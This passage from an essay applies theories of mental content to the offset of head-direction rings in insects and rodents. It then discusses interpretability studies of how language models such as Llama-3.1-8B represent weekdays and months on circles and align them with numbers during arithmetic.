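where *H* and *G* are the angles signalled by the heading and goal bumps, *H*₀ and *G*₀ are the angles that the cell prefers, *k* is the relative strength of the goal input, and *f* is a curve that converts input into firing. The cells of a pair share their goal input but prefer different headings. A single pair would hold the fly to one fixed heading, midway between the two preferred ones. With all 24 cells, the total on the right minus the total on the left gives the turn, and it vanishes when heading and goal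 agree, wherever on the ring that happens.

The cancellation in this circuit is not quite exact because it relies on the cells' preferred angles being arranged symmetrically. In the model, the heading at which the fly stops turning varies around the goal with a standard deviation of 0.06 degrees, enough to put it about a millimetre off course for every metre walked. Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, found that the left-steering cells, the right-steering cells and a third group receive copies of the heading signal shifted by about 120 degrees relative to one another. The wiring sets these shifts relative to the ring, so they don't make the circuit depend on north again.

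*Latent computing by biological neural networks* (Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues, 2025) offers a looser parallel. It studies model networks whose activity encodes a few hidden variables. These variables are determined only up to an invertible linear transformation, but a later stage can read the required information directly from the neurons without identifying the variables.

None of these neuroscientists presents the result as a theory of content. The inference from "the offset drops out" to "the fly need not represent north" is philosophical, and it holds only for tasks in which the offset does drop out.

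### What does not cancel

Suppose that a fly stores its goal while the offset is *d*₁ and steers by it later, when the offset of the heading ring is *d*₂. Then

turn = (*g* + *d*₁) − (*h* + *d*₂) = *g* − *h* + (*d*₁ − *d*₂)

If the offset has changed from 60 to 100 degrees in the meantime, the fly settles on a course 40 degrees to the left of its goal.

Flies seem to avoid this error for days at a time. In *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks*, Weisman, Mohren and colleagues (2025) kept single flies walking in a virtual world for a week or more, and many kept roughly the same direction relative to a bar. In one experiment with 29 flies, the team switched the bar off for twelve hours on three separate nights. A fly's direction of travel the next day differed from the previous day's by 28.6 degrees on average, compared with 23.9 degrees when the bar had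 stayed on overnight. Unrelated directions would differ by about 90 degrees on average.

This is hard to reconcile with half-hour recordings in which the ring's offset sometimes changes spontaneously. Weisman and colleagues leave several explanations open. Days of experience with one bar may make the ring's anchoring to it unusually durable, or the stored goal may shift along with the offset. The flies may also use a different compass, or no compass of this kind. If the first explanation is right, the fly needs the offset to be the same in the morning as it was the evening before.

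Memories of places raise the same problem. The review *from connections to computations* points out that an insect has to store a goal location relative to landmarks and compass cues. Likewise, if a rat stores its map of a room under one offset and reads it under another, every route is rotated.

Signals with separate anchors don't cancel either. Mussells Pires and colleagues trained flies with a wind that blew from a constant angle to the bar, and the flies walked upwind. After the wind stopped and the bar jumped by 180 degrees, the flies typically returned to the direction, relative to the bar, from which the wind had come. Some did this for all six wind directions tested. The wind had set a goal that the flies then kept relative to the bar. Outdoors, such a goal helps a fly only while the wind and the landmark keep the same angle to each other.

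Communication is an extreme case. A honeybee that has found nectar performs a dance that varies with the direction of the food. If the dancer's offset differs from a follower's, the two offsets do not cancel. The bees therefore need a shared external reference, and they use the sun.

Some signals need no offset. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* describes neurons that combine steering signals from the head-direction system with signals from the senses. By that stage, both kinds of signal are commands to turn left or right, so a fly can swerve towards an odour without relating the odour to its compass.

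### Content from function and use

On Ruth Millikan's theory, a state's content depends on its consumer, the later process that uses the state to produce behaviour. In Shea's summary, the state represents the condition that explains how this behaviour has led to survival and reproduction. *Representations gone mental* (Morgan, 2013) relays William Ramsey's complaint that far too many things count as representations on this theory. Adrenaline readies the body for exertion, so it would represent situations that call for exertion, yet readying the body seems no more representational than filtering blood. One can reply that the complaint concerns what makes something a representation, which Morgan also separates from the question of what a representation represents. Millikan's theory could still be right about the second question.

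Shea's own theory also appeals to success, but adds a requirement about how it comes about. Shea starts from task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly, from many starting points, and that have been stabilised by evolution, learning or a contribution to the animal's survival. For machines, deliberate design can play the same part. He then looks for the relations between inner states and the world that explain directly, rather than through further relations, how the system achieves these outcomes. One such relation is correlation. Another is structural correspondence, the match of relations on which the pure structural view relies, but Shea accepts it only if later processing is sensitive to the relations among the states and the relations in the world matter to the task.

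On Shea's account of the rat's place cells, correlation fixes which location each cell represents. The tendency of two cells to activate each other represents that their locations are close together, and the rat uses this tendency to find short routes.

Shea discusses a toy car, invented by the philosopher Robert Cummins, that is closer to the head-direction ring. A pin slides along a slot in a card inside the car, and the car steers right wherever the slot lies right of centre. The car's own movement drives the pin forward, so distance along the card stands in for distance along the track. This works only if the pin starts at the point on the card that matches the car's place on the track. Shea adds that if the car constantly detected where it was, it would no longer be using the correspondence between card and track.

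The ring in the dark is much like the car. A landmark sets the starting point, turn signals then move the bump, and the angle along the ring stands in for the angle the head has turned. When a card is in view and keeps correcting the bump, the animal may be relying mostly on correlation. Shea does not compare the ring to the car, but the comparison fits Shea's division of labour, with the landmark fixing which direction the first state represents and the shape of the ring extending this to the other states.

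Some systems appear to use structure but do not. Honeybee dances vary systematically with direction, but a bee follows one dance without comparing it with another, so Shea classes the dances as organised signs rather than structural representations. Using a relation between two states is not enough either. The brain can judge an object's distance from the difference between the directions of the two eyes, but this difference represents a distance, not a relation between the two directions. The fly's comparison of bumps does seem to use structure, because the angle between the heading bump and the goal bump represents the angle between the heading and goal directions.

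Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, draws a similar distinction between using single states and using the relations among them, but doubts that it explains much. On a loose definition, even an on–off cell with which a cricket detects the ultrasound of bats counts as a structural representation, because one can always find some relation between "on" and "off" that matches a relation between sound and silence. Stricter definitions exclude the cricket's cell, but Artiga worries that the added conditions, rather than structure, then explain what makes these states special. This matters little for the head-direction ring, because the important point is that something in the brain uses the angles, and in the fly we know which cells do.

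Shea's theory gives a clearer answer about the turned card than the informational theory did. Suppose the rat has learned to find food at the north wall, under the card. The bump's relation to the direction of the food directly explains the rat's past success. The bump's relation to the card explains that success only because the card marked the food. So *P* represents a direction in the room, and after the card is moved it is wrong by 90 degrees. If the experimenter had always moved the food with the card, the card's direction would have mattered instead, and the bump would still be correct.

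No success in the new room has yet stabilised what *P* represents. But content can extend to new cases covered by a system that has worked before, and setting an offset and holding it has worked in many rooms. In that case, *P* represents south-west once the landmarks anchor the bump, and a later slip is an error. While the bump is still settling, the theory gives no definite answer about what *P* represents. The two flies have the same task and steer by the same bearing, so their different bumps have the same content.

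With two cards, what *P* represents again depends on the task. If food lies only under the north card, *P* can represent facing north even though it occurs just as often when the rat faces south, because only the northward occasions led to food. Shea makes the same point about prey animals, which often dart away from harmless noises. The rare occasions with a predator explain why they do it. If there is food under both cards, "towards a card" explains the rat's success better, and this content is correct whichever card the rat faces.

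Karen Neander would object to the verdict on the turned card. On Neander's view, which Shea discusses, content depends on what an animal can tell apart, and error requires a malfunction. The rat's eyes and brain worked properly, and it could not have known that someone had moved the card. Shea replies that contents tied to an animal's powers of discrimination are bad at explaining failure. If *P* means only "towards the card", the rat made no error, and the content does not explain why it failed to find food. That reply seems sound to the extent that the rat was looking for food rather than for the card.

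Shea concedes that some indeterminacy will remain. The relations among place cells match both the relations among absolute locations and those among locations relative to landmarks, and there may be no fact about which of these the cells represent. Shea thinks this indeterminacy suits a simple system, which has few parts to support finer distinctions. The indeterminacy is limited, though, because the contents of interacting parts have to fit together. If the heading bump represents a direction relative to the bar, the goal bump must too, because comparing a bar-relative heading with an Earth-relative goal would not explain why the fly stays on course.

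### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan holds that contents like these are not part of the scientific explanation. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, presents her argument in order to answer it. On Egan's view, the theory proper has three components: the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the structures and steps that compute it, and the facts about what its states correlate with in normal surroundings. These are enough to explain why the animal succeeds and sometimes fails. Content is a gloss that scientists add to connect the theory with what interests their readers. For example, a neuroscientist might say that a brain state represents a face, even though "face-like shape" or "two dots above a curved line" would fit the correlations equally well.

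Content is more than a gloss only if it is both essential and naturalistic. It is essential if scientists classify the states partly by their content, and naturalistic if some relation in nature, rather than the scientist's purposes, fixes that content.

Egan's view fully explains the mechanism in the four test cases but gives no answers about content. The rat with the turned card missed its food because its ring followed the card while the food stayed where it was. One researcher may say that the rat mistook east for north, and another that it correctly followed the card, without disagreeing about anything in the rat. The same is true of the new room, the two flies and the two cards.

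Heemskerk accepts both requirements and argues that some neuroscience meets them. The main example is a study of face recognition by Chang and Tsao (2017). According to Heemskerk, the study classifies the brain's states by what they represent, and the contents are fixed by how the system encodes faces and how later stages decode them, not by what readers find convenient. Heemskerk also says "essential" should mean that a change in content must alter either what the system does or how it does it.

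We can apply this test to the fly, although Heemskerk does not. If we shift the offset of both bumps by 90 degrees, every place on the ring corresponds to a new direction in the world, but the fly does exactly what it did before, using the same computation. "North" therefore fails the test as the content of a place on the ring. If we instead change only the angle between heading and goal, from 40 degrees to 20, the fly turns less, so "40 degrees to the right of the goal" passes.

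Egan could answer that this angle already appears in the mathematics as *g* − *h*, so calling it content adds nothing. But the same subtraction could be used to aim a solar panel, so explaining why it keeps a fly on course requires saying that one of the quantities correlates with the fly's heading. Egan's theory proper can include that fact too, since it covers what the states correlate with. The remaining disagreement is over what selects the relevant correlation from the many that hold. If the fly's steering circuit and its record of success single one out, the scientist's interests do not have to. Here Heemskerk and Shea seem to have the better case, at least where the use of the ring is as well understood as it is in the fly.

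### Three readings of a heading

The theories leave three main candidates for what a bump represents: a direction relative to the Earth, a direction relative to the room or a landmark in it, or only whether the present heading matches another heading in the same anchored episode. An anchored episode lasts as long as one landmark or one unbroken run of turn signals keeps the offset fixed. The three candidates differ in which errors they allow.

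| Event | Relative to the Earth | Relative to the card | Same or different within an episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone turns the card 90° while the rat is away, and the ring follows | Wrong by 90° | Correct | Correct, because a new episode has begun |
| Someone turns the card 90° in front of the rat, and the ring follows | Wrong by 90° | Correct once the bump has caught up | Wrong by 90° across the move |
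| The bump drifts 30° in the dark | Wrong by 30° | Wrong by 30° | Wrong by 30° compared with before |
| The ring takes a new offset in a new room | Correct only if the new offset resets the content | Correct for the new room's landmark | Correct |
| Two flies have different offsets | Both correct | Both correct | Both correct |
| The ring switches between two identical cards | Wrong by 180° either before or after | Correct for "towards a card", but not for "towards this card" | Wrong by 180° across the switch |

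Using the room or the card as the reference usually gives the same results, but the results differ when someone moves the card. If the card is turned by 90 degrees and the ring follows it, the ring is wrong by 90 degrees relative to the walls.

The third reading requires the least of the animal, and some neuroscientists already define the compass in a way that fits it. *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* requires each neuron to keep the same direction only over the times and distances that matter to a behaviour, not necessarily from one bout of behaviour to the next. For a fly that holds a bearing for a few minutes, the cancellation argument shows that nothing more is necessary. The third reading can't account for a fly that returns to yesterday's bearing, because that success spans two episodes. Counting the whole week as one episode would cover this case, but it would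 make the third reading hard to distinguish from the second.

The cancellation argument does not rule out the other two readings, because a code with an arbitrary offset can still have definite content. Longitude also has an arbitrary zero, but once charts and clocks share it, a stated longitude has a definite content and can be false. French charts long counted from Paris, which lies 2 degrees and 20 minutes of arc east of Greenwich, so a ship 30 degrees west of Greenwich is 32 degrees and 20 minutes west of Paris. Both figures describe the same place. A captain who takes a position from a Paris chart and sails to it by Greenwich time ends up about 140 nautical miles away at the equator. A stored goal leads to the same kind of error when its offset no longer matches the compass.

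The comparison with longitude is imperfect, because navigators know their convention and could look it up, while nobody agreed on the zero of a rat's ring. But longitude is usable because the chart and the clock share a zero, and in an animal, learning can produce a shared zero without any agreement. An offset that began by chance can give a state a definite content for as long as a landmark maintains the offset and later processes rely on it.

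Whether the code represents direction relative to the Earth or to the landmark depends on which of these explains the animal's success. The landmark need not be visible. *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* reports that the fly's bump stays aligned with its heading when the source of the wind is the reference. Moving the landmark doesn't settle which direction the code represents. In *Neural representation of goal direction in the monarch butterfly brain*, tethered butterflies held arbitrary courses relative to a virtual sun and turned 180 degrees when the experimenters moved the sun by that amount. The butterflies had either correctly kept their angle to the sun or been misled about their direction relative to the Earth.

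The real sun is a better test because it moves across the sky during the day. Keeping a constant angle to the sun leads an animal along a curved path, so an animal has to adjust that angle over time to keep a constant direction over the ground. Honeybees and monarch butterflies can do this. The Earth-relative reading best explains a migrating monarch's behavior, since the butterfly changes its angle to the sun to keep its direction.

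Weisman and colleagues looked for the same adjustment in their flies and found no evidence of it. This favours the landmark-relative reading for the fly, though not decisively. If the flies treated the bar as a distant mountain rather than the sun, they had no reason to adjust, and keeping a constant angle to a distant mountain also means keeping a constant direction over the ground.

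## Finding the offset of weekday and month circles in language models

Language models arrange the weekdays on one circle and the months on another, both in calendar order. As on the head-direction ring, the shape determines the angle between two states, such as Monday and Thursday, but not where on the circle Monday lies. To find out what determines Monday's position, we need to know how these circles form and what their offset could be measured against.

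A model reads text as tokens, and each weekday name is usually a single token. The embedding is a table with one row of numbers for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, each row is a vector with 4,096 dimensions, one per number. The model looks up the row for each token in the text and passes these vectors through 32 layers, each of which adds something to every vector. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP transforms the result. After the last layer, the model uses a second table, the unembedding, to give every token a score, with higher scores for tokens that are more likely to come next. The score is the dot product of the final vector and that token's row, calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

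### Recovering a circle

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) started with 20 sentence templates, such as "On Monday, she missed her train". They ran Llama-3.1-8B on each template with each of the seven days and recorded the vector at the weekday token. They then averaged the 20 vectors for each day to remove most of what is peculiar to any one sentence, and the seven averages are the points of the circle.

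Plotting them requires reducing thousands of dimensions to two, usually with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. Any two of these directions define a plane, and in the right plane the days form a circle.

Gupta and colleagues also checked the order without a plot, and found that the shortest closed route through the seven points in the full space visited the days in calendar order. The spacing was less regular. In a related set of sentences, the gaps between neighbouring days ranged from 44.33 to 59.81 degrees, whereas equal gaps would be 51.4 degrees. They argue that the days are seven separate states rather than parts of a continuous ring, but either way something must determine which state or position represents Monday.

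Some features of such a picture come from the analyst. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the first of these circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, they plotted whichever components showed a circle most clearly. These were usually the second and third, because the first mostly reflected how strongly the model represented a weekday at all. The orientation is also arbitrary because PCA can return either end of a component as positive. The same data can therefore give a clockwise or anticlockwise week, with Monday at the top or the bottom. The analyst also adds any curve between the days. The order of the days and the approximate sizes of the gaps come from the model.

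Nobody can therefore read an offset from the plot, which contains only the days themselves and no outside reference.

### Circles that affect the answer

Engels and colleagues found circles without starting from the weekdays. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a model's vectors by adding together a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped directions that pointed in similar ways, rebuilt the vectors from one group at a time and inspected the results. Among 1,000 groups for GPT-2-small, a 2019 model, one gave a circle of weekdays, another a circle of months and a third a circle of twentieth-century years. In Mistral 7B they found circles of weekdays and months.

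A model can contain a circle without using it. To test this, Engels and colleagues had models complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is". There were 49 weekday prompts, which paired each day with intervals of one to seven days, and 144 similar prompts for months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the weekday prompts and 143 of the month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 has both circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as expected from guessing.

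They then intervened on the circle in the two more capable models. First, they trained a probe, a simple linear map from the model's vector to a point on a circle. For the day with number *α*, the target was

(cos(360° × *α*/7), sin(360° × *α*/7))

At the weekday token, they replaced the point for the actual day with the point for another day and set the rest of the vector to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this moved the scores towards the answer for the new day almost as much as replacing the entire vector did. In a further test on Mistral 7B, they tried points all over the plane, inside and outside the circle. The point's angle largely determined the model's answer.

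The experiment resembles the one in which Kim and colleagues created an artificial bump in a fly, because in both, moving the state around the circle changed what followed. But it does not measure an offset, because the researchers chose how to number the days in the formula. If they had numbered the days from Sunday instead of Monday, the probe's circle and the target points would both have rotated by a seventh of a turn. These rotations would have cancelled, leaving the vector written into the model unchanged.

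### Why months form a circle

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the circle from how often words appear near one another. The proof concerns word-embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from these counts alone.

Let *P*ᵢ be the probability of word *i*, and let *P*ᵢⱼ be the probability that words *i* and *j* occur close together. The quantity that matters is

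*M*ᵢⱼ = 2(*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / (*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

This is 0 if the two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they occur together three times as often as that. Training gives the words vectors whose dot products approximate *M*, so words that often occur together have vectors that point in similar directions.

Suppose that *M* for two months depends only on the interval between them. January and February then have the same value as June and July, or as December and January. If we number the months from 1 to 12, we can write *M*ᵢⱼ = *C*(*i* − *j*), where *C* is the same for an interval forwards or backwards. Each row in the table of these values is the row above shifted by one place.

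Multiplying such a table by a wave returns the same wave, only larger or smaller. To see this, take the wave cos(*θj*), where *θ* is a multiple of 30 degrees so that the wave joins up after twelve months. With *k* = *i* − *j*, we get

Σⱼ *C*(*i* − *j*) cos(*θj*) = Σₖ *C*(*k*) cos(*θi* − *θk*) = cos(*θi*) × Σₖ *C*(*k*) cos(*θk*)

The last step expands the cosine of a difference. This also produces a term with sin(*θk*), but that term vanishes because each forward interval cancels the matching backward one. The same argument works for sin(*θj*). The waves are therefore the eigenvectors of the table, and the word vectors are built from its eigenvectors. After subtracting the average of all the months, the vector for month *m* is

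*v*(*m*) = [*a*₁cos(30°*m*), *a*₁sin(30°*m*), *a*₂cos(60°*m*), *a*₂sin(60°*m*), …]

The sizes *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on depend on how quickly co-occurrence falls as the interval grows. When it falls smoothly, as it does for months, *a*₁ is the largest. PCA therefore picks out the first pair of coordinates, which trace a circle because they are a sine and a cosine of the same angle. The second pair goes round twice a year, so on its own it would put January and July in the same place.

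The next table shows the first pair for four months, with *a*₁ set to 1. The last column gives the coordinates after every month moves two places forward.

| Month | Angle | Coordinates | Coordinates after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 30° | (0.87, 0.50) | (0.00, 1.00) |
| February | 60° | (0.50, 0.87) | (−0.50, 0.87) |
| April | 120° | (−0.50, 0.87) | (−1.00, 0.00) |
| July | 210° | (−0.87, −0.50) | (0.00, −1.00) |

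All the coordinates have changed, but the dot products have not. January and February have a dot product of 0.87 in both columns, January and April have 0, and January and July have −1. In general, the dot product of months *i* and *j* is

*v*(*i*) · *v*(*j*) = *a*₁²cos(30°(*i* − *j*)) + *a*₂²cos(60°(*i* − *j*)) + …

Adding the same number to *i* and *j* doesn't change any term. Reversing the order of the months doesn't either, because an angle and its negative have the same cosine. So the rates at which months occur near other months produce the circle, but any of its 24 rotations and reflections would fit those rates alone equally well.

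Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. The table for the months came close to the required form, and the vectors formed the predicted circle. They also found a similar circle inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, although their proof doesn't cover models of that kind.

Training also determines the word vectors only up to a rotation or reflection of the whole space, and sometimes less precisely than that. Like the choice of axes for plotting neural activity, this ambiguity doesn't affect which month a point represents.

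### What breaks the symmetry in text

In a language model, the months always come with labels. The embedding table assigns the token "January" one input vector, and the unembedding table assigns it one row of weights for computing its output score. This fixed link between a token and its vectors is token anchoring. It gives each of the twelve points on the month circle its own label, whereas on the head-direction ring one label and a turn signal are enough to determine which point represents which direction.

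Token anchoring doesn't require January to be at any particular angle. Suppose we train a model twice, from different random initial weights, on text in which the months are interchangeable. One model may put January where the other puts May. Both can answer correctly as long as each model's later layers and unembedding learn to map its own January position to January. The two models would be like the two flies with different offsets.

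However, seasonal words constrain how the months line up with the rest of the vocabulary. In real text, "ski" appears more often near December than near August, and "beach" shows the reverse pattern. If we moved every month two places along the circle but left "ski" where it was, the vectors would predict the wrong months near it.

Karkada and colleagues tested how much information these words carry. They set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the chance level, which makes *M* zero for those pairs and removes the direct information about the months' order. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but they did not change the text. With 1,000-dimensional vectors and a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of their vectors closely matched the original month-to-month statistics.

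The other words had supplied the missing information. Karkada and colleagues still recovered the order when they used only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words. Replacing the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen" did not work, as expected, because number words have no season. As the number of seasonal words grew, the error shrank roughly in inverse proportion to its square root.

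Karkada and colleagues explain this with a model in which the time of year affects many words at once. Each word is most common in a particular season, and words with nearby seasons tend to occur together. The months' mutual entries make up only 144 of the 625 million entries in the full table, so deleting them barely changes a pattern that thousands of other entries share.

In the simplest version of this model, though, the words' seasons are spread evenly around the year, so moving the months and all the seasonal words forward by the same amount would change nothing. Seasonal words can therefore link December with "ski", but they can't fix the orientation of the whole seasonal vocabulary unless that vocabulary is uneven. In practice it probably is, since a festival such as Christmas has no equivalent six months later. Words such as "weekend" might help fix the orientation of the weekdays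 in a similar way, but Karkada and colleagues tested only the months.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found a similar effect in an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and rebuild it rather than to predict text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage. Months that often appeared together got similar vectors, and the twelve vectors formed a circle. "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with the months in which they usually occur.

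The alignment helped the network rebuild the lists. If "December" was in a passage, its vector raised the score for "Christmas", which often appeared in the same passage. If all twelve months were present, their effects on that score nearly cancelled out.

As Prieto and colleagues gave the network more dimensions, the months' vectors moved towards right angles to one another and the circle faded. This makes the shape even less informative about which vector is which month. If twelve vectors of equal length are all at right angles, one can exchange any two without changing the angles or distances between them, so only the labels can tell them apart.

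Differences in word frequency can also break the symmetry. In one version of the network, the 522 most common words were stored so that a linear readout could recover them, while 4,073 others needed a non-linear one. A month's frequency might therefore affect its vector. But *M* divides out each word's own frequency, so a month can be common without distorting the circle that Karkada and colleagues derive.

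Other irregularities do distort the circle. "May" is also a verb, which pulled its vector away from the other months, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when they found the plane for their word vectors. The distortion in Gemma 2 2B faded when the prompt made clear that the word was a month. Years form an open curve rather than a circle, and the many Wikipedia articles about the two world wars produced kinks in that curve at the war years.

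### Adding months in base 10

Measuring a circle's offset requires something inside the model to compare the circle with. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) investigated how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and found that numbers can serve as this reference.

To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It doesn't use the obvious method of starting at August and turning halfway around the month circle. *a geometric calculator*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, the AI company where some of the researchers work, describes the addition as an efficient reuse of machinery, because the model needs to add ordinary numbers anyway.

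The evidence comes mainly from patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Feucht and colleagues first looked for small sets of dimensions that held the starting month, the interval or the answer. For example, copying only the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December".

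At the last token of the prompt, just before the MLP in layer 18, exchanging the starting month worked in 93.4% of tests and exchanging the interval worked in 97.5%. Just after the MLP, exchanging the two parts no longer worked cleanly, but exchanging the answer worked in 85.2% of tests. The MLP therefore seems to combine the month and the interval. The pattern was similar for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

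They also looked for a circle for the answer at that point in the model and did not find one. The starting month's circle was present at the month token throughout the layers, but no reliable circle for the answer appeared at the last token until layers 22 to 25. This is compatible with the interventions of Engels and colleagues, which acted on the weekday or month token. The model can get the starting month from the circle there even if it does the addition elsewhere.

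Patching between tasks is the most direct evidence that the intermediate result is a number. Feucht and colleagues copied the internal state for "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the state for "six months after August" into a sum, the model output 14. Across the month prompts, this second kind of patching produced the expected number more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. The model never output a month.

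Patching also produced different numbers for different sums that lead to the same month. For March, for example, it produced 3 when the sum was 3 and 15 when the sum was 15. When the model answered a month question wrongly, it had still computed the right sum in 63% of the tests. For "twenty months after October", it could compute 30 but fail to convert it to June.

The model represents these sums on several circles at once, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. None has a period of 12. The number 14 sits at position 4 on the circle with period 10, at position 4 on the one with period 5, and at position 0 on the one with period 2, which marks it as even. Together, the positions on all the circles identify the number.

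Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these circles on ordinary sums, then used the probes to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. On average, the answers moved to the chosen targets. But they had to make the signal ten times its normal strength, and the method largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January". These circles probably don't carry all the information that later layers use.

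Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer-18 MLP. Setting them to zero cut accuracy from 94.6% to 24.1% on ordinary sums, and from 81.3% to 36.8% on month questions with intervals of up to a year. Keeping these 28 and setting the rest of that MLP's neurons to zero left accuracy at 86.4% on the sums and 77.8% on the month questions.

### A circle with a first month

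Llama-3.1-8B adds months less accurately when the answer wraps past December into the next year. It was right every time when the answer fell within the same year, as in "three months after June", but its accuracy fell to 55.0% when the answer wrapped. For weekdays, with the week starting on Monday, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 64.9%. A calculation that only rotated around a circle would treat all starting months alike, so four months after November would be as easy as four months after January, because both are a third of a turn.

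These comparisons mix the difficulty of long intervals with that of wrapping around the cycle, because the intervals went up to two years or two weeks, and every interval longer than one cycle wraps. The last column here separates out the intervals of at most one cycle, using the totals that Feucht and colleagues report.

| | Answer does not wrap | Answer wraps | Answer wraps, interval of at most one cycle |
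|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55.0% | 67% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 64.9% | 89% |

For months, a large gap remains, although the wrapping questions still have longer intervals on average. The gap supports the conclusion of Feucht and colleagues that the first month has a special status in the model, even though the model represents the months in a circle. For weekdays, the remaining difference (20 correct answers out of 21 versus 25 out of 28) is too small to show much. The weekday comparison also assumes that the model's week begins on Monday, which the patching results give reason to doubt.

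### Monday as 5

The model matches each month to its usual number, such as January to 1 and August to 8, both when it turns a month into a number and when it turns the sum back into a month. This is probably because people write dates this way, so text often pairs August with 8.

Weekdays gave a different result. If Monday is 1, the answer to "two days after Thursday" should be 4 + 2 = 6. When Feucht and colleagues copied the model's internal state for this question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to output 10. Other weekday questions also gave numbers that were 4 too high, as if the days were numbered from 5 for Monday to 11 for Sunday.

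This measured offset is the number the model uses for a day minus the day's number in a stated calendar. It stays at 4 as the day and the interval change. If the calendar counted Sunday as 1, Monday would be 2 and the offset would be 3, but Monday would still act as 5 in the model. Numbers can serve as the outside reference because they have their own token anchors, so an output of "10" is unambiguous.

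The shift does no harm if it is the same on the way in and on the way out. Let *m* be the day's number with Monday as 1, and let *k* be the interval. If the model adds *s*₁ when it turns the day into a number and subtracts *s*₂ when it turns the sum back into a day, then

answer = (*m* + *s*₁ + *k* − *s*₂) mod 7

where a result of 0 means Sunday. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are equal, they cancel. For three days after Friday, a shift of 4 turns Friday from 5 into 9, and adding 3 gives 12. Subtracting 4 leaves 8, which is one more than a full week, so the answer is Monday. If the model forgot the shift on the way out, 12 would become 5 and the answer would be Friday, four days too late.

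An ordinary weekday question can't reveal the shift because the shift cancels, as does the shared offset of a fly's heading and goal. It becomes visible only when a number passes between the weekday task and ordinary addition.

Patching from weekdays into sums reveals the input shift, while patching from sums into weekdays tests the output shift. In the latter case, Feucht and colleagues found that treating Monday as 5 predicted the model's answers reasonably well, though not perfectly.

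Another test seemed to give a different numbering. When they steered the weekday answers with the probes from ordinary addition, the results were most consistent with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They say they have no good explanation for this, except that numbering the week from Sunday as 1 is plausible.

The two results may be more consistent than they look. If Monday is 5, Saturday is 10, Sunday is 11 and the following Monday is 12. For weekdays, the researchers steered only the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, where 10 has the same position as 0, 11 as 1 and 12 as 2. Saturday as 0 could therefore be the same numbering with the tens digit dropped. This doesn't settle the matter, because a target of 6 could then mean either Tuesday, as 6, or Friday, as 16. The steering results favour Friday.

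The unembedding table fits this reading. Feucht and colleagues compared its rows for weekdays with its rows for numbers and found that Tuesday was most similar to 16, Wednesday to 17, and Saturday to numbers such as 20 and 30. The last digits of these numbers are 6, 7 and 0, as the shift of four predicts. In the embedding table, the match between weekdays and numbers was very noisy, so the shift on the way in must depend on more than similarity between the tokens' rows.

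Feucht and colleagues suggest that weekdays are harder to align because they have no standard numbering. Some calendars begin the week on Monday and others on Sunday, and people rarely write a weekday as a number. This could explain why the alignment is loose, but not why the shift is four, since neither convention makes Monday 5.

They are confident that the 28 neurons help to answer weekday questions, because setting those neurons to zero cut accuracy from 91.8% to 40.8% for intervals of up to a week. But they call the weekday alignment messy and don't claim to understand how the model numbers the days. They also didn't study how later layers turn a sum back into a day or month, the step where the second shift would have to occur. These results all come from one model, and in another the shift could be different or absent.

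## Testing whether a token anchors a circle as a landmark does

To run a cue rotation on a language model, an experimenter would change something outside the weekday circle and check whether all seven days move around the circle by the same angle. The landmark could be the surrounding text, the order of the days in the prompt, the rows of the model's token tables, or a statement of today's date.

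### What would count as a turn

Let *v*(*d*) be the vector at the token for day *d* in some reference text, measured from the centre of the seven days. Suppose that a change in the text replaces it with

*v*′(*d*) = *R v*(*d*) + *t*

where *R* is a rotation in the plane of the circle and *t* is a shift that is the same for every day. Only *R* corresponds to a change of offset. The shift moves the circle without turning it, like sliding a compass across a table.

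We can separate the rotation from the shift *t* by averaging. The seven original vectors sum to zero because we measured them from their centre, and they still do after a rotation. The average of the seven new vectors is therefore *t*, and subtracting it from each of them leaves only the rotation.

If the model treats the days as seven separate states, a proper turn must also be a whole number of sevenths of the circle, so that Monday's vector lands where Tuesday's or Wednesday's was. A smaller turn would put every day at a place the model may never use.

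A turn can also leave the model's answers unchanged. If every day moves one place forward around the circle, "two days after Monday" still leads to "Wednesday", just as an offset shared by a fly's heading and goal cancels out. To detect the turn from the answers, we need a question that connects the days to something outside the circle, such as which two days make up the weekend.

### Changing the surrounding text

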